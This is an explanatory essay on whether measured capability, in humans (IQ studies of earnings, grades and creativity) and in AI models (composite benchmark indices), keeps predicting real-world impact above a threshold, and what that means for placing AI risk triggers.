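# Does general capability predict dangerous real-world impact above a threshold?

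## The question, and how to state it so that data can answer it

Developers of advanced AI systems, and some of the governments that oversee them, use a model's test results to decide how carefully to handle it. They typically set a risk trigger, a level of measured capability that obliges a developer or regulator to act by adding safeguards, arranging outside review or delaying release. This makes sense only if, near that level, more capable models still tend to have larger effects on the world. Psychologists have argued for decades over much the same question about people: whether intelligence stops mattering once a person has enough of it.

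A badly placed trigger can fire on models that could do no more damage than their predecessors, so that the developer pays for safeguards and users wait for a useful tool with no gain in safety. It can also fail to fire on a dangerous model, because whoever set it assumed that capability had stopped making a difference. The second mistake has a serious argument behind it. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that extra intelligence gives only a limited speed-up, because experiments take time and institutions control access. Luuk concludes that governance should mainly restrict what AI systems may do and what they may know, but grants that these limits are weaker in purely digital work. A regulator who overlooked that exception could stop monitoring capability in digital work, where it still matters.

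### Basic terms

General capability is what performance on many different cognitive tasks has in common, in a person or an AI model. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic. The statistical factor that accounts for these positive correlations is called g, and an IQ score is an estimate of it. The counterpart for AI models is a composite index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Real-world impact means a helpful or harmful change in outcomes outside the test, such as a newly discovered drug or a hacked network.

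The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 120 lies 1.33 standard deviations above average, and about 9% of people score higher.

Correlation and slope are easy to confuse, but slope matters more for a risk trigger because it gives the extra harm to expect from a more capable model. Slope measures how steep the line on a graph is, while correlation measures how tightly the points cluster around it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose each extra standard deviation of ability adds $10,000 to yearly earnings. If earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, the correlation is 0.5. If luck and family money widen that spread to $50,000, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though ability still adds the same $10,000. A weak correlation among very able people is therefore poor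 evidence that more ability no longer raises earnings.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

A plateau point is a level of ability above which more ability doesn't improve the outcome. A minimum requirement is a level below which success is very unlikely. Researchers often call both "thresholds". *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* lists as examples of "threshold hypotheses" the ideas that bilingualism helps thinking only after a person reaches a certain proficiency, and that economic growth raises welfare only up to a point. The bilingualism example is a minimum requirement. The growth example is a plateau, or a peak, since welfare may decline afterwards.

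*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces how this confusion arose in research on creativity. The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed that a high IQ is almost necessary for creative thinking but does not guarantee it. On a graph of creativity against intelligence, the points should then fill a triangle, with low-IQ people bunched at the bottom and high-IQ people spread from bottom to top. Later researchers turned this into a claim that creativity plateaus at an IQ of about 120, but Guilford's own data contradicted them. Of his 25 plots for tasks involving word meanings, 20 were triangular, but the regression line (the line of best fit) had no break, and he concluded that there was no threshold.

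A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 10, and each person's creative output is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and their ability. Average output is then half of ability, so it rises in a straight line. If any output above 6 counts as a success, nobody with an ability below 6 can succeed, so 6 is a minimum requirement. Above 6, the chance of success keeps rising with ability, from 14% at 7 to 25% at 8 and 40% at 10.

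Setting a risk trigger is a decision, and it can be justified even if danger rises smoothly with capability. Towns set speed limits even though the danger of driving rises smoothly with speed. A trigger can still be necessary if danger levels off, because every model past that point may already be dangerous. In that case, the trigger should be set at a lower capability level.

### Where the plateau claim comes from

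The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the plateau claim famous in his 2008 book *Outliers*. He wrote that IQ and success go together only up to a point, and that beyond an IQ of around 120, extra points seem to bring no measurable real-world advantage. He cited the British psychologist Liam Hudson, who held that a mature scientist with an IQ of 130 is as likely to win a Nobel Prize as one with an IQ of 180. On the usual scale, one person in 20 million scores that high, so there are hardly any such scientists to compare.

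In a footnote, Gladwell also quoted the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who in 1980 named four important IQ levels. They are the minimums for attending a regular school (about 50), mastering elementary subjects (75), coping with an academic high-school course (105) and graduating from college with grades good enough for graduate school (115). Jensen added that IQ becomes "relatively unimportant" for ordinary careers above 115, but he insisted that differences in intellect above that level are real, so Gladwell's sentence is much stronger than its source.

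The AI researcher François Chollet applied the claim to machines in a 2017 essay, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes. He wrote that there is no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130, and he used this to argue against the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in AI. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) objected that differences among humans do not limit what a differently built mind could do. In March 2026, in posts that the economics blog Noahpinion reprints, Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements hardly show past some point. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated, partly because added reasoning ability has diminishing returns in the real world.

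Economists have their own version of this idea. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models an economy in which production needs both thinking and physical work. For example, better teaching materials help a school, but someone still has to run the classroom. If the amount of physical work is fixed, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the one before, and output approaches a ceiling. The paper cites studies of high-IQ people as consistent with this.

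These are weaker claims than Gladwell's, in which the curve goes flat at an IQ of 120. In Chollet's analogy, the ball keeps getting rounder. In Kording and Marinescu's model, output keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards a ceiling that moves up when someone builds more machines. Diminishing returns still leave a positive slope, and if the harm is very large, a small positive slope may be enough to justify a trigger.

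### The possible curves

Write X for ability and Y for the average outcome at that ability. The arguments above then come down to a handful of shapes.

| Shape | Formula | Consequence for a risk trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Y = a + bX | Every step up adds the same effect, so the trigger's place depends on how much harm people will accept |
| Plateau | Y = a + bX up to a point τ, constant after it | A trigger above τ separates models that do not differ in effect |
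| Step | Y low below τ, high above it | The trigger belongs just below τ |
| S-curve | Y = L / (1 + e^(−k(X − m))) | Most of the change happens around m |
| Steepening | for example Y = a·e^(bX) | The newest models matter most, and old data understate them |

The S-curve is the hardest shape to identify in practice, because a short piece of it can look like almost any other shape. Its lower end looks like a steepening curve, its middle like a straight line, and its upper end like a plateau. Someone with data only from weak models could confidently fit a steepening curve and be wrong about everything above m.

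### How to test for a shape

The quickest check for a plateau adds a squared term to a straight line: Y = a + bX + cX². A negative c means the curve bends downwards, which many readers mistake for proof of a plateau. If b = 0.5 and c = −0.05, with X in standard deviations from the average, the slope at any point is b + 2cX. It falls from 0.50 at the average to 0.37 at an IQ of 120, and reaches zero only at X = 5, an IQ of 175. In a large sample, that bend could be statistically unmistakable even though higher ability still predicted a higher Y for practically everyone alive. A parabola also cannot level off and stay level, so when it is fitted to data with a true plateau, it tends to show a decline at the top that is not in the data.

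A spline is more flexible. It joins short pieces of curve at chosen points, called knots, and each piece bends to fit the data. This makes it good for a first look, before anyone commits to a shape. It is least reliable at the ends, where there are few people or models, and a trigger depends on the top end.

Segmented regression tests the plateau claim most directly. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break τ:

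Y = a + b₁X + b₂·max(0, X − τ)

The slope is b₁ below the break and b₁ + b₂ above it. A plateau requires b₁ to be positive and b₁ + b₂ to be close to zero. But in the creativity studies, as Weiss and colleagues describe the method, a "threshold" requires only that the two slopes differ significantly. A significant drop from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore counts as a threshold, even though creativity still rises with ability above the break.

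An upper slope that is "not significantly different from zero" is also not enough to show a plateau. Suppose the slope is 0.30 below the break and the estimate above it is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.34. It includes zero, but it also includes 0.30, so the same data fit a line with no break. The data support a plateau only if the whole interval lies below the smallest slope that anyone would care about.

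A researcher who tries every possible position for τ is more likely to find a break that looks real but arose by chance. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* uses three safeguards. The Davies test checks whether there is any break at all when its position is unknown. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes the broken line for its extra parameters when comparing it with simpler ones, and bootstrap intervals show how much the position of the break varies when the analyst redraws the sample many times. The study found the break at an IQ of 102, well below 120. Weiss and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, counted almost as many thresholds as studies. One study put them at IQs equivalent to 85, 100 and 120 for three measures of creative thinking. A fixed property of the human mind should not vary this much. Weiss and colleagues' own analysis of two samples, of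 456 and 438 people, found no threshold with any of three methods.

Segmented regression also assumes that the points scatter equally widely around the line at every level of ability. Guilford's triangle breaks that assumption, so a test for a plateau can be unreliable when ability is a minimum requirement. The oldest method, which splits the sample at 120 and compares the correlations on each side, is worse. The upper group is small and covers a narrow range of scores, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even when the slope is the same throughout.

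Data can refute a claim that impact plateaus with ability only if the claim specifies the population, the ability scale, the outcome, the threshold, and the largest slope above it that would still count as flat. "Intelligence has diminishing returns" is too vague to test in this way. A hypothetical testable claim about AI is that, among models scoring above 150 on a given index, ten more points add less than one percentage point to the share of novices (people with little or no training) who complete a given laboratory procedure with a model's help.

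### "Always rising" and "straight"

A relationship always rises if more ability always means a better average outcome. It is straight if equal steps in ability also bring equal gains. A curve of diminishing returns always rises but isn't straight, so evidence against a straight line is not evidence for a plateau. It is just as common to make the reverse mistake and conclude that each point is worth the same because the top scorers outperform those just below them. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (2011) distinguished the two properties. In four large data sets, performance rose with ability throughout, and the relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom. These results count against Gladwell's plateau and also fit poorly with a straight line.

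### Shape depends on the scale

"Equal steps in ability" requires a scale on which steps are equal, and neither IQ nor any AI index clearly provides one. IQ test makers rank a large sample of people and then assign scores so that the results form a bell curve, so an IQ score reflects a person's rank. Moving from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, while moving from 130 to 145 takes them past about 2%. We can't tell from the test whether the two moves are equal increases in intelligence.

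The simplest AI scores have a cruder problem. As *Position* (2025) points out, most evaluations take a model's capability to be its average share of correct answers, which treats every question as equally informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do better, with the method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used composite. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using one formula:

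score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ is the logistic S-curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every C and D, or if we multiply every C and D by a positive constant and divide every α by it. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they set using an older benchmark, WinoGrande. The published Epoch index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a similar scale, calls its own zero and unit arbitrary.

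Shifting or stretching the capability scale is harmless here, since a straight line stays straight, but bending the scale can change the line's shape. If we replace every C by e^C and every D by e^D, and put logarithms into the formula to compensate, the predicted scores are identical. Benchmark results therefore can't favour either version, yet an impact that rises in a straight line on the first scale flattens on the second. Ho and colleagues link C to a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They find that the horizon grows as e^(3.69C), so as C rises from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5, the horizon grows about 48-fold. An impact that rises steadily with C would therefore show diminishing returns when plotted against hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that horizons refer to something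 outside the test, while the Epoch index does not, which lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. Even so, nobody has shown that hours are the natural unit for harm.

Sometimes the plateau is built into the definition of the intelligence scale. Luuk measures intelligence from 0 to 1 and defines 1 as the level beyond which further increases make no material difference. In the accompanying simulations, the score is the probability that an agent goes straight to the best available hypothesis, and raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 speeds progress by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.12. The gain could hardly have been large, because an agent at 0.9 already goes straight to the best hypothesis 90% of the time.

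Respacing the ability scale without changing the order of scores can change how steeply the outcome rises, but not whether it rises or stays flat over a given stretch. Gladwell's hard plateau can therefore be tested using only a correct ranking of ability. Anyone who claims diminishing returns also needs to justify the chosen scale.

Even the ranking of models depends on how the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single score for general intelligence has about equally plausible alternatives that weight the tasks differently. If model A scores 80 on coding and 40 on knowledge, and model B scores 55 and 60, then A leads by 60 to 57.5 with equal weights, but B leads by 58.5 to 52 when knowledge gets 70% of the weight. In practice the indices agree fairly well. *Messier* (2026) reports a rank correlation of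 0.84 with the Epoch index across 74 models, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports one of 0.91 to 0.99 between its own scale and the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is enough agreement to separate old models from new ones, but models with similar scores can still change order from one index to another, and a trigger has to separate such models.

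The outcome also needs a scale, and the choice of scale can by itself create or remove a plateau. Suppose capability on some task is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At a log-odds of x, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The last column gives the chance of completing 20 such tasks in a row, if each succeeds or fails independently.

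| Log-odds | Success on one task | Failure on one task | 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 87% |

Raising the log-odds of success from 1 to 3 adds 22 percentage points to the success rate. Going from 3 to 5 adds only four, so on a graph of success rates the curve looks close to its maximum. But the second step cuts failures about sevenfold, and it raises the chance of 20 successes in a row by more than the first step did. There is therefore no plateau between 3 and 5 for a project that fails at the first error. The curve flattens much earlier for an attacker who can try 20 times and needs to succeed only once. At a log-odds of −3, a single attempt works less than 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is already 62%.

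## Testing human data for a point where ability stops mattering

Gladwell's claim is one of the few versions of the plateau idea that data can refute, because he specified where the plateau begins, at an IQ of about 120. A random sample of 300 people contains only about 27 who score that high, too few to show whether higher scores still predict better outcomes above that level. The useful tests therefore use very large samples, mostly from armies, colleges and national surveys.

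### Grades and job performance

In *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty tested two competing hypotheses, "good enough" (Gladwell's view) and "more is better". *Gladwell Was Wrong*, a NeoAcademic blog post on the study, describes the four data sets they used, which covered 170,286 people.

| Data set | People | Ability measure | Outcome |
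|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | US soldiers, late 1980s | Cognitive score from a military aptitude test | Ratings of job performance |
| College Board | Students who took the SAT | SAT score | Grade average, standardised within each school |
| Project TALENT | High-school seniors, from 1960 | Composite of several tests | College grades |
| National Education Longitudinal Study | Eighth-graders, 1988 | Verbal and mathematics tests | Later college grades |

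The researchers drew a smoothed curve through each scatterplot without assuming any shape. They tested for a bend with squared and higher terms, once for everybody and once only for people more than one standard deviation above average (an IQ above 115). They also cut the ability range into four bands and compared the slopes. Performance kept rising with ability by every method, usually faster at the top.

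A ceiling on either the ability test or the outcome can distort the curve. If the ability test is too easy, very good and brilliant students all get the top score. The brilliant ones pull up the average outcome at that score, so the end of the curve looks steeper than it is. Arneson and colleagues checked that ability scores did not bunch up at the top. A ceiling on the outcome has the opposite effect. Nobody can do better than straight A's, so grades tend to flatten among the best students even if they keep learning more. Three of the four data sets use grades, so this bias favoured Gladwell's view, but the curve still didn't flatten.

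The steepening is less certain than the rise, because it depends on how the test makers spaced their scores. There is also less evidence about work than about college, because only Project A measured job performance. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies of ability and job performance found a nonlinear relationship, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance level. But most workplace studies are small and could easily miss a bend near the top of the ability range.

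### Income, health and other life outcomes

Grades and supervisors' ratings measure real-world impact only indirectly. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) compared ability in youth with later outcomes, including education, income, health, body mass index, depression and social life. Its 48,558 participants came from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, the British Cohort Study and two US National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. These representative studies began as early as 1957.

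Brown and colleagues measured each link with R², the share of the differences in an outcome that ability accounts for. The average R² ranged from 0.002 to 0.256 depending on the outcome, equivalent to correlations of about 0.04 and 0.51. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only 0.001 on average, and most of the exceptions did not reappear in other cohorts or survey years. They found no level at which higher scores stopped being beneficial, and no sign that high ability does harm.

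Brown and colleagues found that adding a squared term raised R² by an average of 0.001, which on its own is weak evidence against a plateau. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line up to an IQ of 120 and is flat above it, and its correlation with ability is 0.4. Adding a squared term to the straight line then raises R² by only about 0.0026, because 91% of people are below 120. If the correlation is 0.25, the increase is 0.001, the same as the average they found.

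The slope among people above 120 is a much better test of whether ability stops mattering. In a cohort of 12,000, about 1,100 people score that high. If the overall correlation is 0.4, that is enough people to estimate the slope to within about 0.13, so a slope of 0.4 would be easy to distinguish from zero. Arneson and colleagues ran this kind of test separately on people above 115, so their result is stronger evidence on this point than the small R², even though their outcomes are narrower.

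A correlation can also be near zero because the relationship is curved. Gladstone and Barrett studied 5,858 members of the British Cohort Study, who had taken eight ability tests at age 10 and reported their finances in their forties. Ability correlated weakly with belonging to a pension plan (0.23), savings (0.13) and the ratio of debt to income (0.01). Most of the relationships ran in the same direction across the whole range of ability, but people with low ability and people with high ability both owed less than those in the middle. One explanation they offer is that lenders turn away people with low ability, while people with high ability earn enough not to need the credit.

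### The dispute over top earners

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the scores of about 59,000 men on a compulsory military test to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at one standard deviation above average, an IQ of about 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

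Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) reported that ability was unrelated to the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that, judged by cognitive ability, top earners are no more deserving than people who earn half as much.

News coverage went further. In *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, wrote that the biggest earners "aren't that much smarter than the average person", though an IQ of 115 is higher than that of 84% of people. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where one of the three researchers worked, was more careful and noted that the study covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

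#### Two ways to read the same data

Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by wage and calculated the average ability at each wage. Gladwell's claim is about the average success at each level of ability, which he says stops rising at an IQ of 120. If ability and income together followed a two-dimensional bell curve, both averages would form straight lines. Real incomes don't follow a bell curve because a few people earn enormous amounts, so the two lines can curve in quite different ways.

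An invented population of 10,000 people illustrates this. The percentages are the chances that someone with a given IQ ends up in each pay band.

| IQ | People | Ordinary pay (€30,000) | High pay (€70,000) | Top pay (€200,000) | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 | 94% | 5% | 1% | €33,700 |
| 120 | 1,800 | 60% | 38% | 2% | €48,600 |
| 140 | 200 | 30% | 66% | 4% | €63,200 |
| Average IQ in the band | | 103 | 116 | 108 | |

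In this population, average pay rises by about €15,000 with each step in IQ, including the step from 120 to 140, and each step doubles the chance of top pay. Yet average IQ falls from 116 in the high pay band to 108 in the top band, because people with an IQ of 100 are so numerous that the lucky 1% of them who reach top pay (80 people) outnumber everyone else in that band (44 people). Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that intelligence stops mattering, or even hurts, near the top of the pay scale.

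The opposite mistake is to rule out a plateau because the highest earners also have the highest average ability. If pay rose with ability up to an IQ of 120 and then stayed flat, average IQ could still rise all the way up the pay scale, approaching 127, the average for everyone above 120.

Someone placing a risk trigger needs to know the average outcome at each level of ability. The Swedish study instead found a plateau in the average ability at each level of outcome, which matters for its question of whether merit justifies very high pay.

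#### Luck as an explanation

Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like a plateau because they thought that family background and early lucky breaks matter more than ability at the top. Their argument builds on a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In the model, simulated people, most of them with near-average skill, go through repeated trials in which skill raises the chance of success. If past results don't affect later ones, the number of successes rises in a straight line with skill. Denrell and Liu then let each success make the next one more likely, as when a first good job leads to a better one. When this effect is strong, the people with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with slightly fewer. Highly skilled people are rare and have little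 room to improve on an excellent record, so many of the people at the top are moderately skilled and had a lucky start.

Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, give an example from pop music, using 8,297 acts in the US charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Liu and Tsay cite the Swedish earnings as another case of the same pattern. But Denrell and Liu built their model so that more skill always raises the chance of success. Even if their explanation of the Swedish data is right, it gives no reason to think that extra ability stops helping the person who has it.

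#### Finland and Norway

Within weeks of the Swedish paper, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*. He had test scores for 476,000 men born between 1962 and 1979, and mainly used those born by 1974, whose earnings he could follow from age 35 to 45. The Swedish study used the same ages and also sorted men by earnings. Up to about the 90th percentile of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs looked remarkably alike. Above that, the Swedish curve flattened and the Finnish one got steeper.

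Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged 8 percentiles higher on the ability test than men at the 80th. Men in the top 1% averaged another 12 percentiles higher, at the 80th percentile of ability. The share in the highest of the army's nine ability grades reached 29% among the top 1% of earners. In Sweden, the equivalent share was flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above that.

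Neither the weighting of the ability test nor the treatment of top wages in the Finnish data produced this result. Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, which could exaggerate the link, but the army's own nine-point scale gave almost the same shape. The wage records replace every wage in the top 1% with the group's median, which should blur the differences among the highest earners and make a plateau more likely.

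Terviö then sorted the men by ability instead, which is the comparison that tests Gladwell's claim, and found no plateau. Average earnings rank rose in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster after that. The steepening was clearer when earnings were measured in euros.

A year later, Terviö joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare Finland with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* reprints their abstract. The results were very similar in the two countries. Top-percentile earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom percentile. The relationship between ability and earnings was steepest at the upper end, whether the researchers sorted the men by earnings or by ability.

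#### What could explain the difference

The Swedish and Finnish studies disagree even when both sort men by earnings, so the conflict can't come from one sorting by earnings and the other by ability. Random variation is also an unlikely cause, because the top 1% of the Swedish sample is about 594 men, which makes the standard error of their average score only about 0.04 standard deviations. Luck and family advantage might well produce a plateau in Sweden, but that wouldn't explain why they don't produce one in its neighbours.

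Terviö considered whether men missing from the data could explain this. The Swedish army tested recruits before they began their service, and its data cover 94% of native-born men. The Finnish army tested men who had already started, and its data cover 80% overall but about 85% of top earners. The missing 15% are too few to matter much. The top 1% of earners average the 80th percentile of ability, while men at the 90th percentile of earnings average the 68th. For the top 1% to average the 68th as well, all the missing men would have to have scored at the very bottom of the test.

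A more promising explanation is that wages exclude income from capital. Company owners can often take profits as dividends instead of salary. If the ablest high earners in Sweden do this more than others, they will be missing from the top of the wage ranking. *The Capital Advantage* (Bastani, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) found in Swedish tax and military records that ability is more strongly associated with capital income than with labour income, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. However, Terviö found that excluding self-employment income made little difference in Finland, which counts against it.

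Effort on the test might also matter. If many future top earners in Sweden didn't try, their scores would be noisy and too low, but to explain the difference, this would have to apply mainly to the top tenth of earners and only in Sweden. The last possibility is that the Swedish labour market does reward ability differently at the top. Terviö could not think of a mechanism and called the difference a mystery. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have released a replication package for the comparison of Finland and Norway (*tervio/steeper-at-the-top*). The obvious next step is to run the same analysis on the Swedish registers, with one definition of income for all three countries.

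### Creativity

Creativity is where the figure of 120 has its longest history, though Weiss and colleagues found no threshold there. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar verdict. Several of the studies that reported a threshold had fairly small samples, while several larger studies and reviews found none. (Wai and Brown also co-wrote the study of four cohorts, so these are not two independent opinions.)

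One problem is that "creativity" covers at least two different outcomes. Many studies test divergent thinking by asking people for as many ideas as they can think of, such as unusual uses for an everyday object. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis that puts the correlation between intelligence and these tests at 0.25, rising to between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers tell people to be creative and score their answers for originality. Correcting for measurement error brings it to about 0.40. Creative achievement, such as publishing a novel or patenting an invention, is closer to real-world impact, but its correlation with intelligence is only 0.16 (0.19 for science). Much of that evidence comes from a single questionnaire in which people report their own achievements.

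With a correlation of 0.16, a plateau is very hard to detect or rule out. To tell a slope of 0.16 from zero among people above 120, a researcher would need more than 900 of them, which means a random sample of at least 10,000. In a sample of 300, the estimated slope could easily be off by 0.8 in either direction. Small studies will therefore find thresholds in some samples and not in others even if the true relationship is linear, which is roughly the pattern in the literature.

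Some researchers propose a narrower version of the hypothesis. Wai and Brown mention a study in which a threshold appeared only among people low in openness to experience, the personality trait linked to curiosity and imagination. That could be true, but dividing people by personality as well as IQ makes the groups even smaller, so the finding needs a large replication before it can be treated as strong evidence. Wai and Brown also describe positive, straight-line relationships between ability and creative achievement within exceptionally talented groups.

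Guilford's original idea that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creative achievement holds up best. Wai and Brown cite work in which people with below-average reasoning in childhood rarely went on to creative achievements, and many people with high scores didn't either. They suggest that ability may help partly by giving people access to opportunities, since someone who can't get into a good graduate programme has little chance to be creative in physics.

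### Minimum requirements in hard courses

Difficult college courses are a good place to look for a minimum level of ability needed to do well, because both ability and the outcome are measured fairly precisely. In 2010, Stephen Hsu and James Schombert used a scatterplot to report that at one US university, no physics or mathematics student with an SAT mathematics score below about 600 (on a scale from 200 to 800) had averaged above 3.5 in those subjects, where 4 is a straight A.

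*Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* (Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett, 2024) tested this with 628 mathematics majors and 526 physics majors, each group from 31 colleges. Two mathematics students (0.3%) and nine physics students (1.7%) broke the rule. Because there were so few exceptions, Zhou and colleagues concluded that they had replicated the threshold, and called mathematical ability a "virtually necessary condition".

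Those percentages overstate the evidence for a minimum score, because most of the students counted scored above 600 and could not have been exceptions. The mean score was 698, with a standard deviation of 72. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about 55 mathematics students and 45 physics students scored below 600. Two of those mathematics students, or about 4%, had an average above 3.5, so 600 was close to a real minimum in mathematics. In physics, nine of the 45 did, or 20%, compared with about 35% of all physics students by a similar estimate. For physics students, a score below 600 lowered the odds of success considerably but did not come close to ruling it out.

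Zhou and colleagues also used necessary condition analysis, which measures how empty the upper left corner of a scatterplot is, where people with low ability and high success would appear. The analyst draws a line along the top edge of the points and divides the empty area above it by the whole area in which points could fall. The result, d, runs from 0 (no constraint) to 1, and values below 0.1 count as small. They found a d of 0.09 for both majors. The method gives no margin of error for d, so results from small samples are hard to interpret.

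Their larger test used 47,238 students taking introductory organic chemistry, a notoriously hard course, at 130 colleges.

| SAT mathematics score | Students | Share who got an A |
|---|---|---|
| Below 400 | 277 | 3% |
| 400–500 | 2,906 | 6% |
| 500–600 | 12,843 | 10% |
| 600–700 | 21,050 | 17% |
| 700–800 | 11,114 | 28% |

The chance of an A rises at every step, and the last step brings the biggest gain in percentage points, so there is no plateau at the top. There is also no sharp floor at the bottom, where d was only 0.03. Of the 277 students with scores below 400, 14 still got better than a B. Selection may have hidden a harder floor, through a form of collider bias, since many weak students avoid such courses or drop out of them, and those who stay may be unusually determined.

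Unlike a ceiling, a true floor would matter to a risk trigger because systems below it would need less attention. The organic chemistry results look more like a slope that gets gentler towards the bottom than a floor, and that kind of slope is riskier to rely on. A 5% chance of success is a good reason for an adviser to steer one student towards another course, but it is a poor safeguard against a harmful act that thousands of people might attempt, since some of them would probably succeed.

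### A rising slope and a small share of success

In the large studies, people with more ability do better on average, and this continues well past an IQ of 120. The exceptions are the Swedish earnings and the scattered creativity results. The highest group in the Finnish analysis is the top 1% of men by ability, which begins at an IQ of about 135. We can't tell from these samples what happens far above that level, but researchers have studied the top 1% separately.

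Ability does not explain most of the differences in people's success. Even for the outcome most strongly linked to ability in the study by Brown and colleagues, it accounted for only about a quarter of the differences between people. An outcome can rise steeply with ability even when ability explains a small share of the differences. In *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?*, one standard deviation of ability went with 34% more income at age 29 in a US cohort that researchers began to follow in 1979, and with only 8.2% more in Project TALENT, which began in 1960. After adjusting for social background, the figure for the later cohort was still about 30%. Yet a link of that strength (a standardised coefficient of 0.27) corresponds to only about 7% of the differences in income.

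In the Finnish data, the middle half of men in the top 1% of earners spanned 0.9 standard deviations of ability, or about 13 IQ points, compared with 1.5 standard deviations in the lower half of the earnings scale. Some high-scoring men in Finland and Norway earned very little, while almost none of the lowest-scoring men were top earners. Terviö also cites a study of Finnish patents, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

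## Correcting for a narrow range of scores

Studies of scientists, chess players and other highly selected groups often find almost no correlation between ability and success. This may reflect a plateau, or it may reflect range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when the sample covers only part of the range of scores. A correlation equals the slope (the average change in outcome per point of ability) times the spread of ability, divided by the spread of the outcome. Ability varies much less among very able people than in the general population, but their outcomes vary only a little less, because luck, health and motivation still differ from person to person. The correlation therefore falls even if the slope stays the same.

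### The formula and a worked example

Suppose ability and some outcome have a correlation of 0.50 in the whole population, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The slope of outcome on ability is then also 0.50. The top 2% on the ability test have IQs above about 131, and most of them score only just above that. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.333 (5 IQ points instead of 15), while their outcomes still have one of 0.88. The slope is the same in this group, so the correlation is 0.50 × 0.333 / 0.88, or 0.19. Ability accounts for less than 4% of the variance in outcome among them, compared with 25% in the population.

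The standard formula gets there in one step. R is the correlation in the population, and u is the standard deviation of ability in the selected group divided by the one in the population:

r = Ru / √(1 + R²(u² − 1))

Researchers usually have the opposite problem, because they know only r, the correlation in the selected group. Solving for R, with U = 1/u, gives:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.19 and U = 3, R comes to 0.50 again.

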